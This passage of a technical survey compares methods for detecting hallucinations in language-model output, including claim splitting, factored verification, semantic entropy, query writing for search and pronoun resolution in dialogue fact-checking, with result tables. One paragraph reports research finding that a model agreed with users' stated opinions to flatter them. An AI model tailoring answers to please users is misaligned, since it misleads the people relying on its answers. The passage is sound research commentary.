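At about the same time, in *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) applied a similar procedure to summaries. They work at Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant. Their verifier receives the summarized document, so it doesn't rely on memory. They count a claim as hallucinated if that document doesn't support it, even if the claim is true.

A language model first splits the summary into claims. GPT-4 then reads the document and one claim at a time, and the program records the probability that GPT-4 assigns to "Yes" as the answer to whether the document supports the claim. The probability that the whole summary is correct is the product of these numbers:

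P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

If a summary contains four claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.81. If one of them contains a "he" that the verifier can't resolve and its probability drops to 0.30, the product is 0.26. The program flags a summary when the product falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, one unresolved pronoun is enough to flag this summary. (The paper prints the rule the other way round, which would flag the summaries that GPT-4 rated most likely to be correct.) The harmonic mean that Hu and colleagues use would give 0.62 for the same four claims, and the program would not flag the summary.

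The product also falls as a summary gets longer. Fourteen claims at 0.95 each give only 0.49. George and Stuhlmüller multiply the probabilities because they assume "for simplicity" that each claim is correct or incorrect independently of the others. Unresolved references break this assumption. If two of the four claims depend on the same "he" and both drop to 0.30, the product is 0.08, although only that one reference needs fixing.

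ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so George and Stuhlmüller had the model reason about each claim, with quotations. They counted each "Yes" as 1 and each "No" as 0, so a single "No" makes the product zero.

### Separate checks or one prompt

George and Stuhlmüller tested Factored Verification on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark in which one of two summaries of a document contains a subtle error. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

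| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step about the whole summary | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| Listing and checking all claims in a single prompt | 63.3% | not tested |
| Checking each claim in a separate prompt | 71.2% | 76.2% |

With ChatGPT, the single prompt did about as well as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and separate prompts added 7.9 points, so most of the improvement came from running the checks separately. GPT-4 gained only 0.7 points over step-by-step reasoning, or 28 items out of 4,000, which suggests that separate checks help a stronger model less.

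The prompt for splitting the summaries called for all the claims but included no instruction about pronouns. This may not have mattered much on this benchmark, because the verifier also had the document and could often use it to identify who "he" was. If the document was about two men, though, the verifier could still pick the wrong one.

George and Stuhlmüller then checked summaries that language models had written from eight scientific abstracts to answer 200 questions from Elicit's users. To save money, they treated each sentence as a claim, skipped sentences without a citation and gave the verifier only the abstracts that the sentence cited. The citations make unresolved references less dangerous. If a sentence begins "The study found" and ends with a citation, the program can fetch the right abstract even though the words don't identify the study.

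George and Stuhlmüller also read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They therefore multiplied all the reported error counts by two thirds, which gave an estimate of 0.84 unsupported claims per GPT-4 summary. After GPT-4 or ChatGPT criticised each faulty sentence and GPT-4 revised its summary, the estimate fell to 0.46. The adjustment is rough because revision should leave fewer real errors, so false alarms may make up more than a third of what the verifier still flags. They also applied it to ChatGPT's verdicts, which they had not audited.

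How much the revisions helped depends on which model judged them. These are the unadjusted numbers of unsupported claims per summary, before and after revision:

| Summary by | Criticism by | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 1.55 → 1.19 | 0.84 → 0.37 |

Each time, the improvement looks larger when the same model is both critic and judge. After ChatGPT revised its own summaries using its own criticism, ChatGPT found a third fewer errors than before, but GPT-4 found slightly more than before. George and Stuhlmüller averaged over both critics and both judges to reduce this effect, but the averages still include cases in which a model judged revisions based on its own criticism.

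Factored Verification also reports that GPT-4 added errors when it criticised and revised its own summaries without separate checks. The starting figure for this test doesn't match the paper's main results, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### Sub-questions that refer to earlier answers

Some questions, like the one about where Acme's founder was born, depend on an answer that the model doesn't have yet. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, deal with this by leaving a placeholder. They call the method factored decomposition. To find the maiden name of the wife of basketball's record scorer, the model first writes:

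1. Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record?
2. Who is the wife of *answer 1*?
3. What is the maiden name of *answer 2*?

The model answers the first question in a separate prompt and gets LeBron James. It then rewrites the second question as "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" and answers that separately too. The answer, Savannah James, completes the third question in the same way. When no questions are left, a final prompt gives the model the original question with all the sub-questions and answers.

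To prevent unresolved references, the instructions tell the model that somebody else will answer each sub-question without seeing the original problem, so it must never write "the teacher" or "the father" without explaining who that is. The prompt for answering tells the model to reply "Unknown" if it lacks the context, and gives "What is the dog's name?" as one example. Allowing "Unknown" is safer than forcing a guess because the program can then distinguish a badly worded question from a false claim.

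The instructions didn't always work. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, and that it might repeat them unchanged after receiving no answer. One of their own worked examples also contains a wrong reference. The first question asks for the prime numbers between 1 and 10, and the second asks for the largest number in *answer 2*, which is its own answer, instead of *answer 1*.

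Filling in an answer makes the next question clear, but that question may be about the wrong person. A model with older knowledge would name Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who held the NBA scoring record until February 2023, and then look for his wife's maiden name. Unlike Pavlíček and colleagues' program, factored decomposition doesn't check the name against a source before asking the next question.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, rather than checking facts. They tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed, since it should change often if the model relies on its written reasoning.

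| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | Answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no reasoning | 79.7% | 16.6 points | not applicable |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions answered in one prompt | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

The last two rows show the effect of isolating sub-questions in separate prompts. The damage from the user's suggestion fell by two thirds, because the prompts for the sub-questions did not contain the suggestion, but accuracy also fell by 3.8 points. Unanswerable sub-questions may explain part of that loss, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not measure how much.

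In a further experiment, users described their opinions and then asked a related question. The model's answers disagreed with the user 14.7% of the time when it answered the sub-questions in separate prompts, compared with 5.2% when it answered them in one prompt. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think this happened because the model left the user's views out of its sub-questions, and so didn't have the information it needed to flatter the user. Missing context can therefore make a model look impartial, and a checker that agrees with a draft less often isn't necessarily better at finding its errors.

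### Later work on models that check themselves

Newer models have long since surpassed the ones that produced the 2023 scores, but researchers are still studying whether a model can find its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

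Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who seems to have made the mistake. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, the blind spot is 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. These models don't produce long reasoning before they answer, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct errors they would otherwise have left uncorrected.

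Tsui had planted most of these errors. When he moved mistakes that models had really made into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a draft as somebody else's work therefore seems to help models correct few genuine mistakes. Chain-of-Verification goes further by hiding the draft from the model when it answers, which Tsui did not test.

A fresh conversation may not help much either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models as reviewers on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. When the model that wrote a piece reviewed it in a new session, it scored an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant. Song's earlier report, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found a clear advantage for the new session, but the later paper excludes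 one run because its records may not be the model's unedited output. The reviewer still read the whole text in the new session, so this result isn't evidence against asking isolated questions.

Using a second model gave a larger gain. One review by the original model in a new session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

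None of this gives a model knowledge it lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification can confirm a wrong answer if the model has no outside data. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that their method gave more accurate biographies on average than PerplexityAI, which searches the web, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts, where the lack of outside data matters. They suggest letting the model use a search engine when it answers the verification questions.

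## Turning each claim into a question for the model or a search engine

In Chain-of-Verification, the model is sent each question once, but a program can also send the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. If the model gives a different birth year each time, the year in its draft was probably a guess. This test needs no outside source, but the question has to make clear whom it is about.

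In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) present a score for detecting what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in picking each word. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model gave the right form of a protein on some tries and a wrong form on others. The method can't catch an error that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

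### Counting meanings instead of wordings

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are worded differently but mean the same thing, so the program first sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each entails the other. The program then computes the semantic entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

P(Cᵢ) is the probability that an answer falls into group *i*. The program can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. If those probabilities aren't available, the program uses the share of sampled answers in the group. This simpler version did about as well. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. If ten answers have ten different meanings, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

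Farquhar and colleagues measured AUROC on short questions, with ten answers to each. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the day, so the program counted two meanings and treated a correct answer as doubtful. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule so that entailment in one direction is enough, provided neither answer contradicts the other.

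### From a biography to a set of questions

Having the model write each sentence of a biography again doesn't work well, because it may describe the person's family one time and their career the next. The sentences then differ even if the model is sure of all the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore go through questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes questions to which the claim would be the answer.
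3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question several times.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim.
5. It averages the entropy over all the questions about the claim.

The researchers tested this on biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. They judged 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies false. Each claim got six questions, and each question got three new answers, for 2,700 answers in all.

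Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than either of two simpler checks. In the first, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. In the second, they also showed it the new answers before asking. But once they had discarded the most doubtful 20% of the claims, slightly more of the remaining claims were accurate with the second check than with semantic entropy. The test was also small, with only 45 false claims.

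Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how the model split every biography. They say the main source of errors was question writing, because the questions sometimes missed obvious parts of a claim. They used six questions per claim partly to cover those gaps.

### When the question is at fault

Suppose a program samples ten answers to a question about Marie Curie's birth, first with her name in the question and then without it.

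| Question | Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| When was Marie Curie born? | all ten agree | −1 × ln 1 = 0 |
| When was she born? | five groups of two | −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |

The first row shows that the model can give Curie's correct birth date. In the second row, its answers are guesses about five different women, and the score makes the date look like a confabulation. A program that deletes doubtful claims would delete this true one because the question was badly written.

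Farquhar and colleagues avoid most unresolved references by including the user's request and the biography up to that point in the prompt for each answer, so the model can resolve words like "she". However, the new answers may all repeat an error from an earlier sentence. Chain-of-Verification avoids this by leaving the draft out of the prompt.

To handle refusals, the program sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "unclear". That makes sense if the model lacks the information, such as a date. But a model might also answer "unclear" because the question doesn't identify the person it is about, and the program can't distinguish the two cases.

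Adding the original claim to the answers helps when the model misreads a question the same way every time. Suppose it takes "she" to be Curie's daughter Irène and gives her birth date three times. The three answers alone would have an entropy of 0, which looks like certainty. Adding the original claim as a fourth item creates a group of three and a group of one, which raises the entropy to 0.56 out of a possible 1.39. The higher entropy indicates some uncertainty, but it doesn't identify the question as the cause.

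Averaging over six questions also limits the effect of a single bad question. If one question is unanswerable and scores 1.39 while the other five score 0, the claim's average is only 0.23. Averaging does not help if the claim itself is faulty, since all six questions may then have the same fault.

### How question-based scoring compares with its rivals

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares several ways to score claims without outside evidence. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each claim by comparing it with Wikipedia.

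In the question-based method, a model turned each claim into one question, and the tested model answered it six times. In the main alternative, which is simpler, the tested model wrote ten more responses to the original request, and an entailment model estimated how strongly each response supported the claim. A third method built a network linking claims to the responses that entailed them, and rated the central claims as more reliable. The researchers also asked models to state how likely each claim was to be correct.

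These AUROC scores are averages over the five models. For methods with several variants, the average uses the best variant for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with ten new responses | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Network of claims and responses | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Ask for the likelihood of the claim | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Ask a question about the claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |
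| Ask questions about the whole sentence | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it measures how well the method finds sentences that contain an error. Asking questions about single claims did worst, and it also takes many more calls to a model. A response with 25 claims needs 176 extra calls, while comparing it with ten new responses needs 11.

The paper's main explanation is that small claims make bad questions. Take the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asked "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model may answer "comedian", "writer" or "singer", which are also correct. Because the answers vary, a true claim looks doubtful. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The original sentence lists all her professions, so it can be turned into "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", which has one complete answer. All these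 questions name her, so resolving unclear references would not fix this problem.

Farquhar and colleagues had about seven claims per biography, while the biographies in this comparison had 22 to 24. Their larger claims were probably easier to turn into questions. The comparison also used one question per claim instead of six, and its formula leaves out the original claim. If a draft gives Curie's birth year as 1859 and all six answers give 1867, the answers agree perfectly and the false date gets a high score. The poor result therefore partly reflects the use of a simplified version of the method.

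Question-based scoring did better at rating whole responses. When the program checked whether the answers contradicted each other, the average score of a response's claims correlated with its accuracy at 0.37 to 0.61 on the science and geography questions, depending on the model. This was the best result of any method for three of the five models. For the biographies, the comparison with new responses was again better.

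*IUQ* (2026) still uses questions, combining them with a comparison of several sampled responses. According to its abstract, it outperforms earlier methods on two widely used collections of long answers.

### Why a missing name matters more to a question

In the audit of 410 claims mentioned earlier, the most common fault was that a claim needed surrounding text, which affected 13 claims (3.2%). The researchers also found one claim that misstated the response and three that the model had failed to extract. The instructions prohibited pronouns as the subject of a claim, but the model could still use them elsewhere in the sentence or use descriptions such as "the award".

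According to the paper, these 13 claims show a particular difficulty for question-based methods. The claim "She was born in 1867", taken from a biography of Marie Curie, illustrates this. When the program compares the claim with ten new responses, all ten are biographies of Curie, because the model wrote them from the same request. An entailment model that finds "Marie Curie was born in 1867" in each of them will probably accept the claim, although a biography that mentions Curie's daughters could still mislead it. But a question built from the same claim may reach the model without a biography to show who "she" is.

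The model that writes the question could put the name back, since it sees the whole response. But its instructions, adapted from Farquhar and colleagues' prompt, are to write questions that fit "in the context of the preceding original text". That was safe when the answering model also saw the text. In the comparison, the scoring formula treats the answers as replies to the question alone, but the prompt doesn't require the question to make sense without the text.

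Still, 3.2% of claims is far too few to explain why question-based scoring fell 0.08 to 0.16 behind the comparison with new responses. More likely causes are questions with several right answers and the lack of a comparison with the original claim.

### Writing the claim and the search query together

A question for a search engine must be as clear as one for a model, but it must also be short. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the claim from the search query, as does SAFE, another checker in which a language model writes the queries. The claim should contain all the context a verifier needs, while the query can focus on the detail most likely to be wrong. For the false claim "Johann Strauss II is Mozart's father", a good query is "Who is Mozart's father?"

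Usually, one prompt extracts the claims and another turns each claim into a query without seeing the response. Xu and colleagues trained a single model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, to read the user's question and the response, list the claims and then write a query for each. Because the model can still see the response when it writes the queries, it can restore a name missing from a claim. The program sends each query to Google, and a verifier compares the claim with the top ten results.

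The training data came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote claims and queries in separate steps for 4,000 answers in English and Chinese. The same model then screened its output, checking whether the answer supported the claims, whether the claims covered all the facts, and whether each claim made sense on its own. It also checked that the queries were relevant, concise and usable in a search engine.

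Only 61.8% of the claims passed the test for standing alone on the first attempt, while over 90% passed each of the other tests. Xu and colleagues rewrote and rescreened the failures until they had more than 3,000 good examples, and trained the model on 1,800 of them.

The 38% failure rate is far above the audit's 3.2%, although both sets of instructions discouraged pronouns. The answers and the judges differed, so neither figure is a general rate for extracted claims. Xu and colleagues' judge may even have been too lenient. They write that the judge was given each claim in isolation, but their printed prompt also includes the question and the answer, which can make it easy to overlook information missing from the claim. In their example, "The archive includes scripts" fails, and the version that passes describes an archive about Robert De Niro in "the Special Collections department". That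 version still omits the university's name, though De Niro's name is probably enough for a search.

### What joint writing gained

Xu and colleagues tested the system on ANAH, a set of English and Chinese answers in which each sentence is labeled for hallucination. The table covers the sentences that each version could settle, about 1,600 of 1,876. The F1 score measures how well each version found the false ones.

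| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and queries together, all training data screened | 78.9% | 74.2 |
| Together, only the queries screened | 78.3% | 72.9 |
| Together, only the claims screened | 77.1% | 71.2 |
| Together, nothing screened | 77.4% | 72.3 |
| Full system, but with the claims as search queries | 76.6% | 70.2 |
| Claims and queries in separate prompts | 76.0% | 71.0 |

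The full system was 2.9 points more accurate than separate prompts. Most of the gain came from English, where accuracy rose by 4.4 points, compared with 1.1 in Chinese. Xu and colleagues credit joint writing, but their comparison changes several things at once, since the separate prompts went to Qwen3-32B without extra training. A fairer comparison uses the joint model trained on unscreened data, because Qwen3-32B wrote that data with separate prompts. The gain in that comparison is 1.4 points, or about 22 sentences, which could be chance.

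Screening only the claims did not help overall, raising accuracy by 1.2 points in English but lowering it by 2.3 in Chinese. Because the claims had to pass three tests, this result doesn't isolate the effect of making them self-contained, but it provides no evidence that cleaner claims are enough by themselves. Searching with the claims instead of the queries lowered F1 by 4 points, so wording that works for the verifier may make a poor search query.

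Xu and colleagues also had people check 100 of the verifier's verdicts against the search results. The checkers agreed with the verifier on 91.4% of the 93 claims that the results could settle. Xu and colleagues conclude that most errors arise earlier, when the claims and queries are written. Pavlíček and colleagues found the opposite in their first test, but they had chosen their passages for relevance, while Xu and colleagues searched the open web.

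Joint writing also still leaves the verifier with unclear references, because the verifier receives the claim and the search results but not the response. A query that names De Niro may find the right archive, but if the claim still says "the archive", the verifier has to treat the two as the same. Its instructions allow the label "irrelevant" only when absolutely necessary and require "hallucination" if relevant results don't support the claim. The verifier can therefore label a true claim with an unclear reference a hallucination even after a successful search.

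## Replacing pronouns in dialogue before checking: gains in search, losses in verdicts

Replacing "he" with the right name before checking gives both the search engine and the verifier a clearer claim. Researchers have tested this mainly on conversations, where people rarely repeat a name that the other person has just used. Most of these tests use the dataset from *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), in which the checker has to compare the last turn of a conversation with Wikipedia. In one example, somebody mentions having family in Ireland and gets the reply "I haven't. It is an island in the north Atlantic right?" The reply is correct, but without the previous turn nobody can tell that "It" means Ireland.

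The dataset contains 22,245 such replies, which Gupta and colleagues call claims, although some are several sentences long. Crowd workers wrote about half of them. Programs made the rest by negating true replies, swapping names or giving a chatbot irrelevant evidence to reply from. Workers then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

*BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) reports at least one pronoun in 42.1% of the claims. Not all of those claims need the conversation to be understood, because the pronoun's antecedent may be in the same claim. But the count leaves out definite descriptions and ellipsis.

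Gupta and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, adding the last two turns of the conversation to the claim. This raised document recall, the share of relevant Wikipedia articles that the search finds, from 60.8% to 75.0%. But their verifier's accuracy hardly changed, rising from 68.1% to 69.2% when it had the correct evidence and falling from 52.4% to 51.6% when it had to use what the search found.

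### Better document recall, slightly worse verdicts

Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, rewrote the claims instead. They ran a coreference program, SpanBERT, on the conversation and replaced each reference with the earliest expression that the program had matched to it. These are their results on DialFact, in per cent:

| Measure | Original claims | References replaced |
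|---|---|---|
| Document recall | 56.85 | 67.0 |
| Recall of evidence sentences, top five results | 44.06 | 42.71 |
| Accuracy of verdicts on the selected evidence | 54.19 | 53.86 |
| Accuracy of verdicts on the correct evidence | 58.73 | 58.60 |

(Park and Zubiaga quote the second and third rows under different names.)

The search found many more of the right articles, but the program then picked slightly fewer of the right sentences from them. Chamoun and colleagues attribute the drop to references that SpanBERT linked to the wrong antecedent. If a claim names the wrong thing, the program picks the sentence most similar to it, which comes from the wrong article. A wrong name can also change whether the correct evidence supports the claim. That second effect was only 0.13 points, or about 15 claims, and may be due to chance.

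Two other kinds of rewriting did worse. A model trained to restore omitted words as well as references raised document recall only to 59.56% and made many errors. Another model turned chatty claims into formal English and lowered every score. For example, it changed "Brown is the color of hair that is the thinnest" to "Brown is the hair color that is thin". The evidence that brown hair is thicker than fair hair but thinner than red refutes the original claim but does not clearly refute the new one.

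The best search needed no rewriting. Chamoun and colleagues took the ten articles that best matched the claim and added the best match for each earlier turn. This reached a document recall of 81.9%, compared with 76.5% for a search that joined the claim to the last two turns. The advantage didn't come from fetching more articles, since recall was still 80.1% when they took only five articles for the claim, which lowered the average total to 7.8.

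The method also favours sentences from articles that fit the whole conversation. In one case, someone asks whether the Guns N' Roses album *Appetite for Destruction* was well received, and the reply begins "Yes it reached number five on the 'Billboard' 200". Without this adjustment, the program picked a sentence about the chart success of Taylor Swift's song "Blank Space", and the verifier labelled the claim "not enough information". With the adjustment, the program found that the album had reached number one, and the verifier refuted the claim.

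The verifier that Gupta and colleagues trained was right on 51.6% of claims with evidence from their own search and 54.4% with evidence from this one. Accuracy improved, but by much less than the gains in recall might suggest.

### No target or a false target

A program that searches with the whole conversation can fetch an article about each person "he" might refer to, and an article about the wrong person does little harm. If the program instead replaces "he" with a name in the claim, it has to pick one person, and both the search and the verdict depend on that choice.

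Suppose two people are discussing Elvis Presley and his manager, Tom Parker, who came from the Netherlands. One speaker makes a statement about Elvis that begins with "he".

| Statement about Elvis | "He" left in place | "He" = Elvis | "He" = Tom Parker |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi. (true) | depends on what the search finds | supported | refuted |
| He was born in the Netherlands. (false) | depends on what the search finds | refuted | supported |

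An unresolved reference doesn't specify whom to search for, so the search may find nothing useful, or it may find a man who happens to fit. If the reference is resolved to the wrong man, the search finds good evidence about him, and the verifier reasons correctly from it to a verdict about the wrong man. In the example, this error reverses both verdicts.

To make false claims for DialFact, Gupta and colleagues replaced a name in a reply with another of the same type, sometimes one from the same conversation. A coreference program can create the same kind of false claim by accident when it replaces a pronoun with the wrong person's name.

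A false target is also harder to catch. *TriQua* (2026) prompts a model to check an extracted fact by reading it by itself and looking for words that point to something outside it. If there are none, the fact passes. "Tom Parker was born in Tupelo" contains no such word, so this check alone would accept it.

### Why programs choose the wrong antecedent

A careful program would replace a pronoun only when its antecedent is clear. In *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025), language models had trouble telling clear cases from ambiguous ones. The test used 1,930 sentences that mention two people and then refer to one of them with a pronoun. In about half, the meaning favours one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question". The others are ambiguous, as in "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him".

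| Who answered | Clear pronouns resolved correctly | Ambiguous pronouns recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to answer "ambiguous" if in doubt | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to answer "ambiguous" if in doubt | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| o3, told to answer "ambiguous" if in doubt | 41.6% | 73.2% |

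When asked a plain question, the models usually picked someone even when the sentence gave no reason to. When Shore and colleagues allowed them to answer "ambiguous", GPT-4o and o3 also gave that answer to many clear sentences, while Llama kept guessing. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they could answer "probably Matthew", which counted as correct on a clear sentence and as recognising doubt on an ambiguous one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling clear sentences from ambiguous ones.

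The errors may also vary by gender. When GPT-4o had to choose from the same five answers as the human participants, it gave a definite, correct answer for 52% of clear sentences about men but only 35% of those about women. The human participants showed little difference (53% and 49%). If this carries over to biographies, a checker would pick the wrong target more often when the subject is a woman.

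### A gate for doubtful rewrites

Park and Zubiaga let a program propose a rewrite and then test whether to use it. They rewrite each DialFact claim in stages, so that the effect of the pronouns can be measured separately:

1. Expand contractions, so that "it's" becomes "it is".
2. Add missing punctuation.
3. Correct the capital letters.
4. Replace pronouns whose antecedent is in the conversation.

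In the last stage, a coreference program called Maverick proposes up to ten antecedents, and Llama 3.1 8B picks one. The program leaves the "it" in "It is raining" alone because that word doesn't refer to anything.

The gate then uses an entailment model to test whether the conversation plus the original claim (*D*) entails the rewrite (*R*), and whether *R* entails *D*.

- *e* is the lower of two probabilities: that *D* entails *R*, and that *R* entails *D*.
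- *c* is the higher of two probabilities: that *D* contradicts *R*, and that *R* contradicts *D*.
- *sim* is a measure of how similar the original and rewritten claims are in meaning, with 1 for identical.

score = 0.4*e* + 0.2*sim* + 0.4(1 − *c*)

If the score reaches a threshold, the program uses the rewrite; otherwise it uses the original claim. Park and Zubiaga chose thresholds of 0.50 for search and 0.70 for verdicts, based on DialFact's validation claims. For example, a rewrite with *e* = 0.6, *sim* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.05 scores 0.24 + 0.19 + 0.38 = 0.81 and passes both thresholds. One with *e* = 0.1, *sim* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4 scores 0.46 and fails both. Similarity gets the lowest weight because a claim with the wrong name in it can still look much like the original.

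Going back to the original claim avoids the risk of replacing a pronoun with the wrong name, but the claim then doesn't show who or what the pronoun refers to. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, instead leaves out sentences whose meaning it can't determine.

The entailment test would reject almost everything if applied strictly, since "Elvis was born in Tupelo" can't entail a whole conversation. The entailment model must have been more lenient, because rewrites in the published examples scored 0.76 to 0.82, which is only possible if *e* was at least 0.40. Park and Zubiaga had also adjusted the model's probabilities to make them less extreme.

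The rewrites in those examples were uneven. In one, "He was born in Tupelo" became "Elvis was born in Tupelo", as intended. In another, the claim was "Remember when heartbreak hotel came out? The public hated it at first!" The program replaced "it" with the song's title, which was already in the claim. In the third, "It premiered on amc" became "The show premiered on amc", which still doesn't identify *The Walking Dead*. All three scores were above both thresholds. The gate checks whether a rewrite fits the conversation, so it can pass one that can't be understood on its own.

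### Three tests of the same rewrites

Park and Zubiaga tested search and verdicts separately, then together. In the search test, they used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and measured how much of the relevant material was in the top 180 passages. In the verdict test, they gave the verifier the correct evidence. In the combined test, they gave it only the passage that the full search system ranked first.

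| Version of the claim | Search: BM25 recall (%) | Correct evidence: macro-F1 | Retrieved evidence: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.89 | 61.09 | 22.60 |
| Contractions, punctuation and capitals corrected | 73.22 | 61.22 | 22.88 |
| Pronouns replaced as well | 76.54 | 61.85 | 20.73 |
| Pronouns replaced, with the gate | 76.53 | 62.93 | 23.22 |
| Everything rewritten in one prompt | not tested | 56.93 | not tested |

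Tidying the language made almost no difference. Replacing pronouns improved the search and, with the correct evidence, slightly improved the verdicts. But with retrieved evidence, it lowered macro-F1 by 1.87 points despite the better search. The gate more than offset this loss.

The gain in search is much smaller than the ten points that Chamoun and colleagues found, probably because Park and Zubiaga's query always included the conversation, even for the original claims. The name a pronoun referred to was usually in the query already, so the rewrite only repeated it. Chamoun and colleagues searched with the claim alone, so replacing a pronoun could add a missing name.

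By default, the verifier also saw the last two turns of the conversation. Park and Zubiaga repeated the test with correct evidence but no conversation, which is closer to how most decompose-then-verify systems work. Replacing pronouns lowered macro-F1 slightly, from 63.56 to 63.41, although one might expect it to help most in this setting. Chamoun and colleagues found a similarly small loss with correct evidence. With the gate, macro-F1 rose to 64.83.

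Correct evidence can hide the harm from an unresolved pronoun, because the verifier can often tell from the evidence who "he" is, as in Factored Verification. Replacing the pronoun with the right name then adds little, but using the wrong name introduces a conflict with the evidence. This verifier also scored 2.5 points higher on the original claims when it didn't see the conversation.

Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, produced the one-prompt version, making all the changes at once. It was told to replace a pronoun only if the antecedent was clear. In the three published examples it left every pronoun in place, even where Elvis was the only man in the conversation. The version's poor score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of replacing pronouns. Park and Zubiaga think the model blurred details that mattered for refuting a claim, and the F1 score for refuted claims did fall from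 76.8 to 67.6.

The gate accepted only 0.92% of these one-prompt rewrites, or about 109 claims, yet macro-F1 was 60.40, compared with 61.09 for the original claims. About half of those 109 rewrites would have had to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one to cause the reported drop in accuracy, which seems like a lot.

### Why refuted claims suffered

With retrieved evidence, the whole loss from replacing pronouns came from refuted claims. These are the F1 scores for each verdict:

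| Version of the claim | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.45 | 15.99 | 49.37 |
| Pronouns replaced | 3.03 | 9.57 | 49.60 |
| Pronouns replaced, with the gate | 4.56 | 14.84 | 50.24 |

To refute a claim, the verifier needs conflicting evidence about the same subject. Suppose the false claim is "He was born in Memphis" and the search finds a passage about Elvis's birth in Tupelo. The verifier can take "he" to be Elvis and refute the claim. If the rewriter has replaced "he" with another man's name, the passage is no longer about the person in the claim, and the correct verdict is "not enough information".

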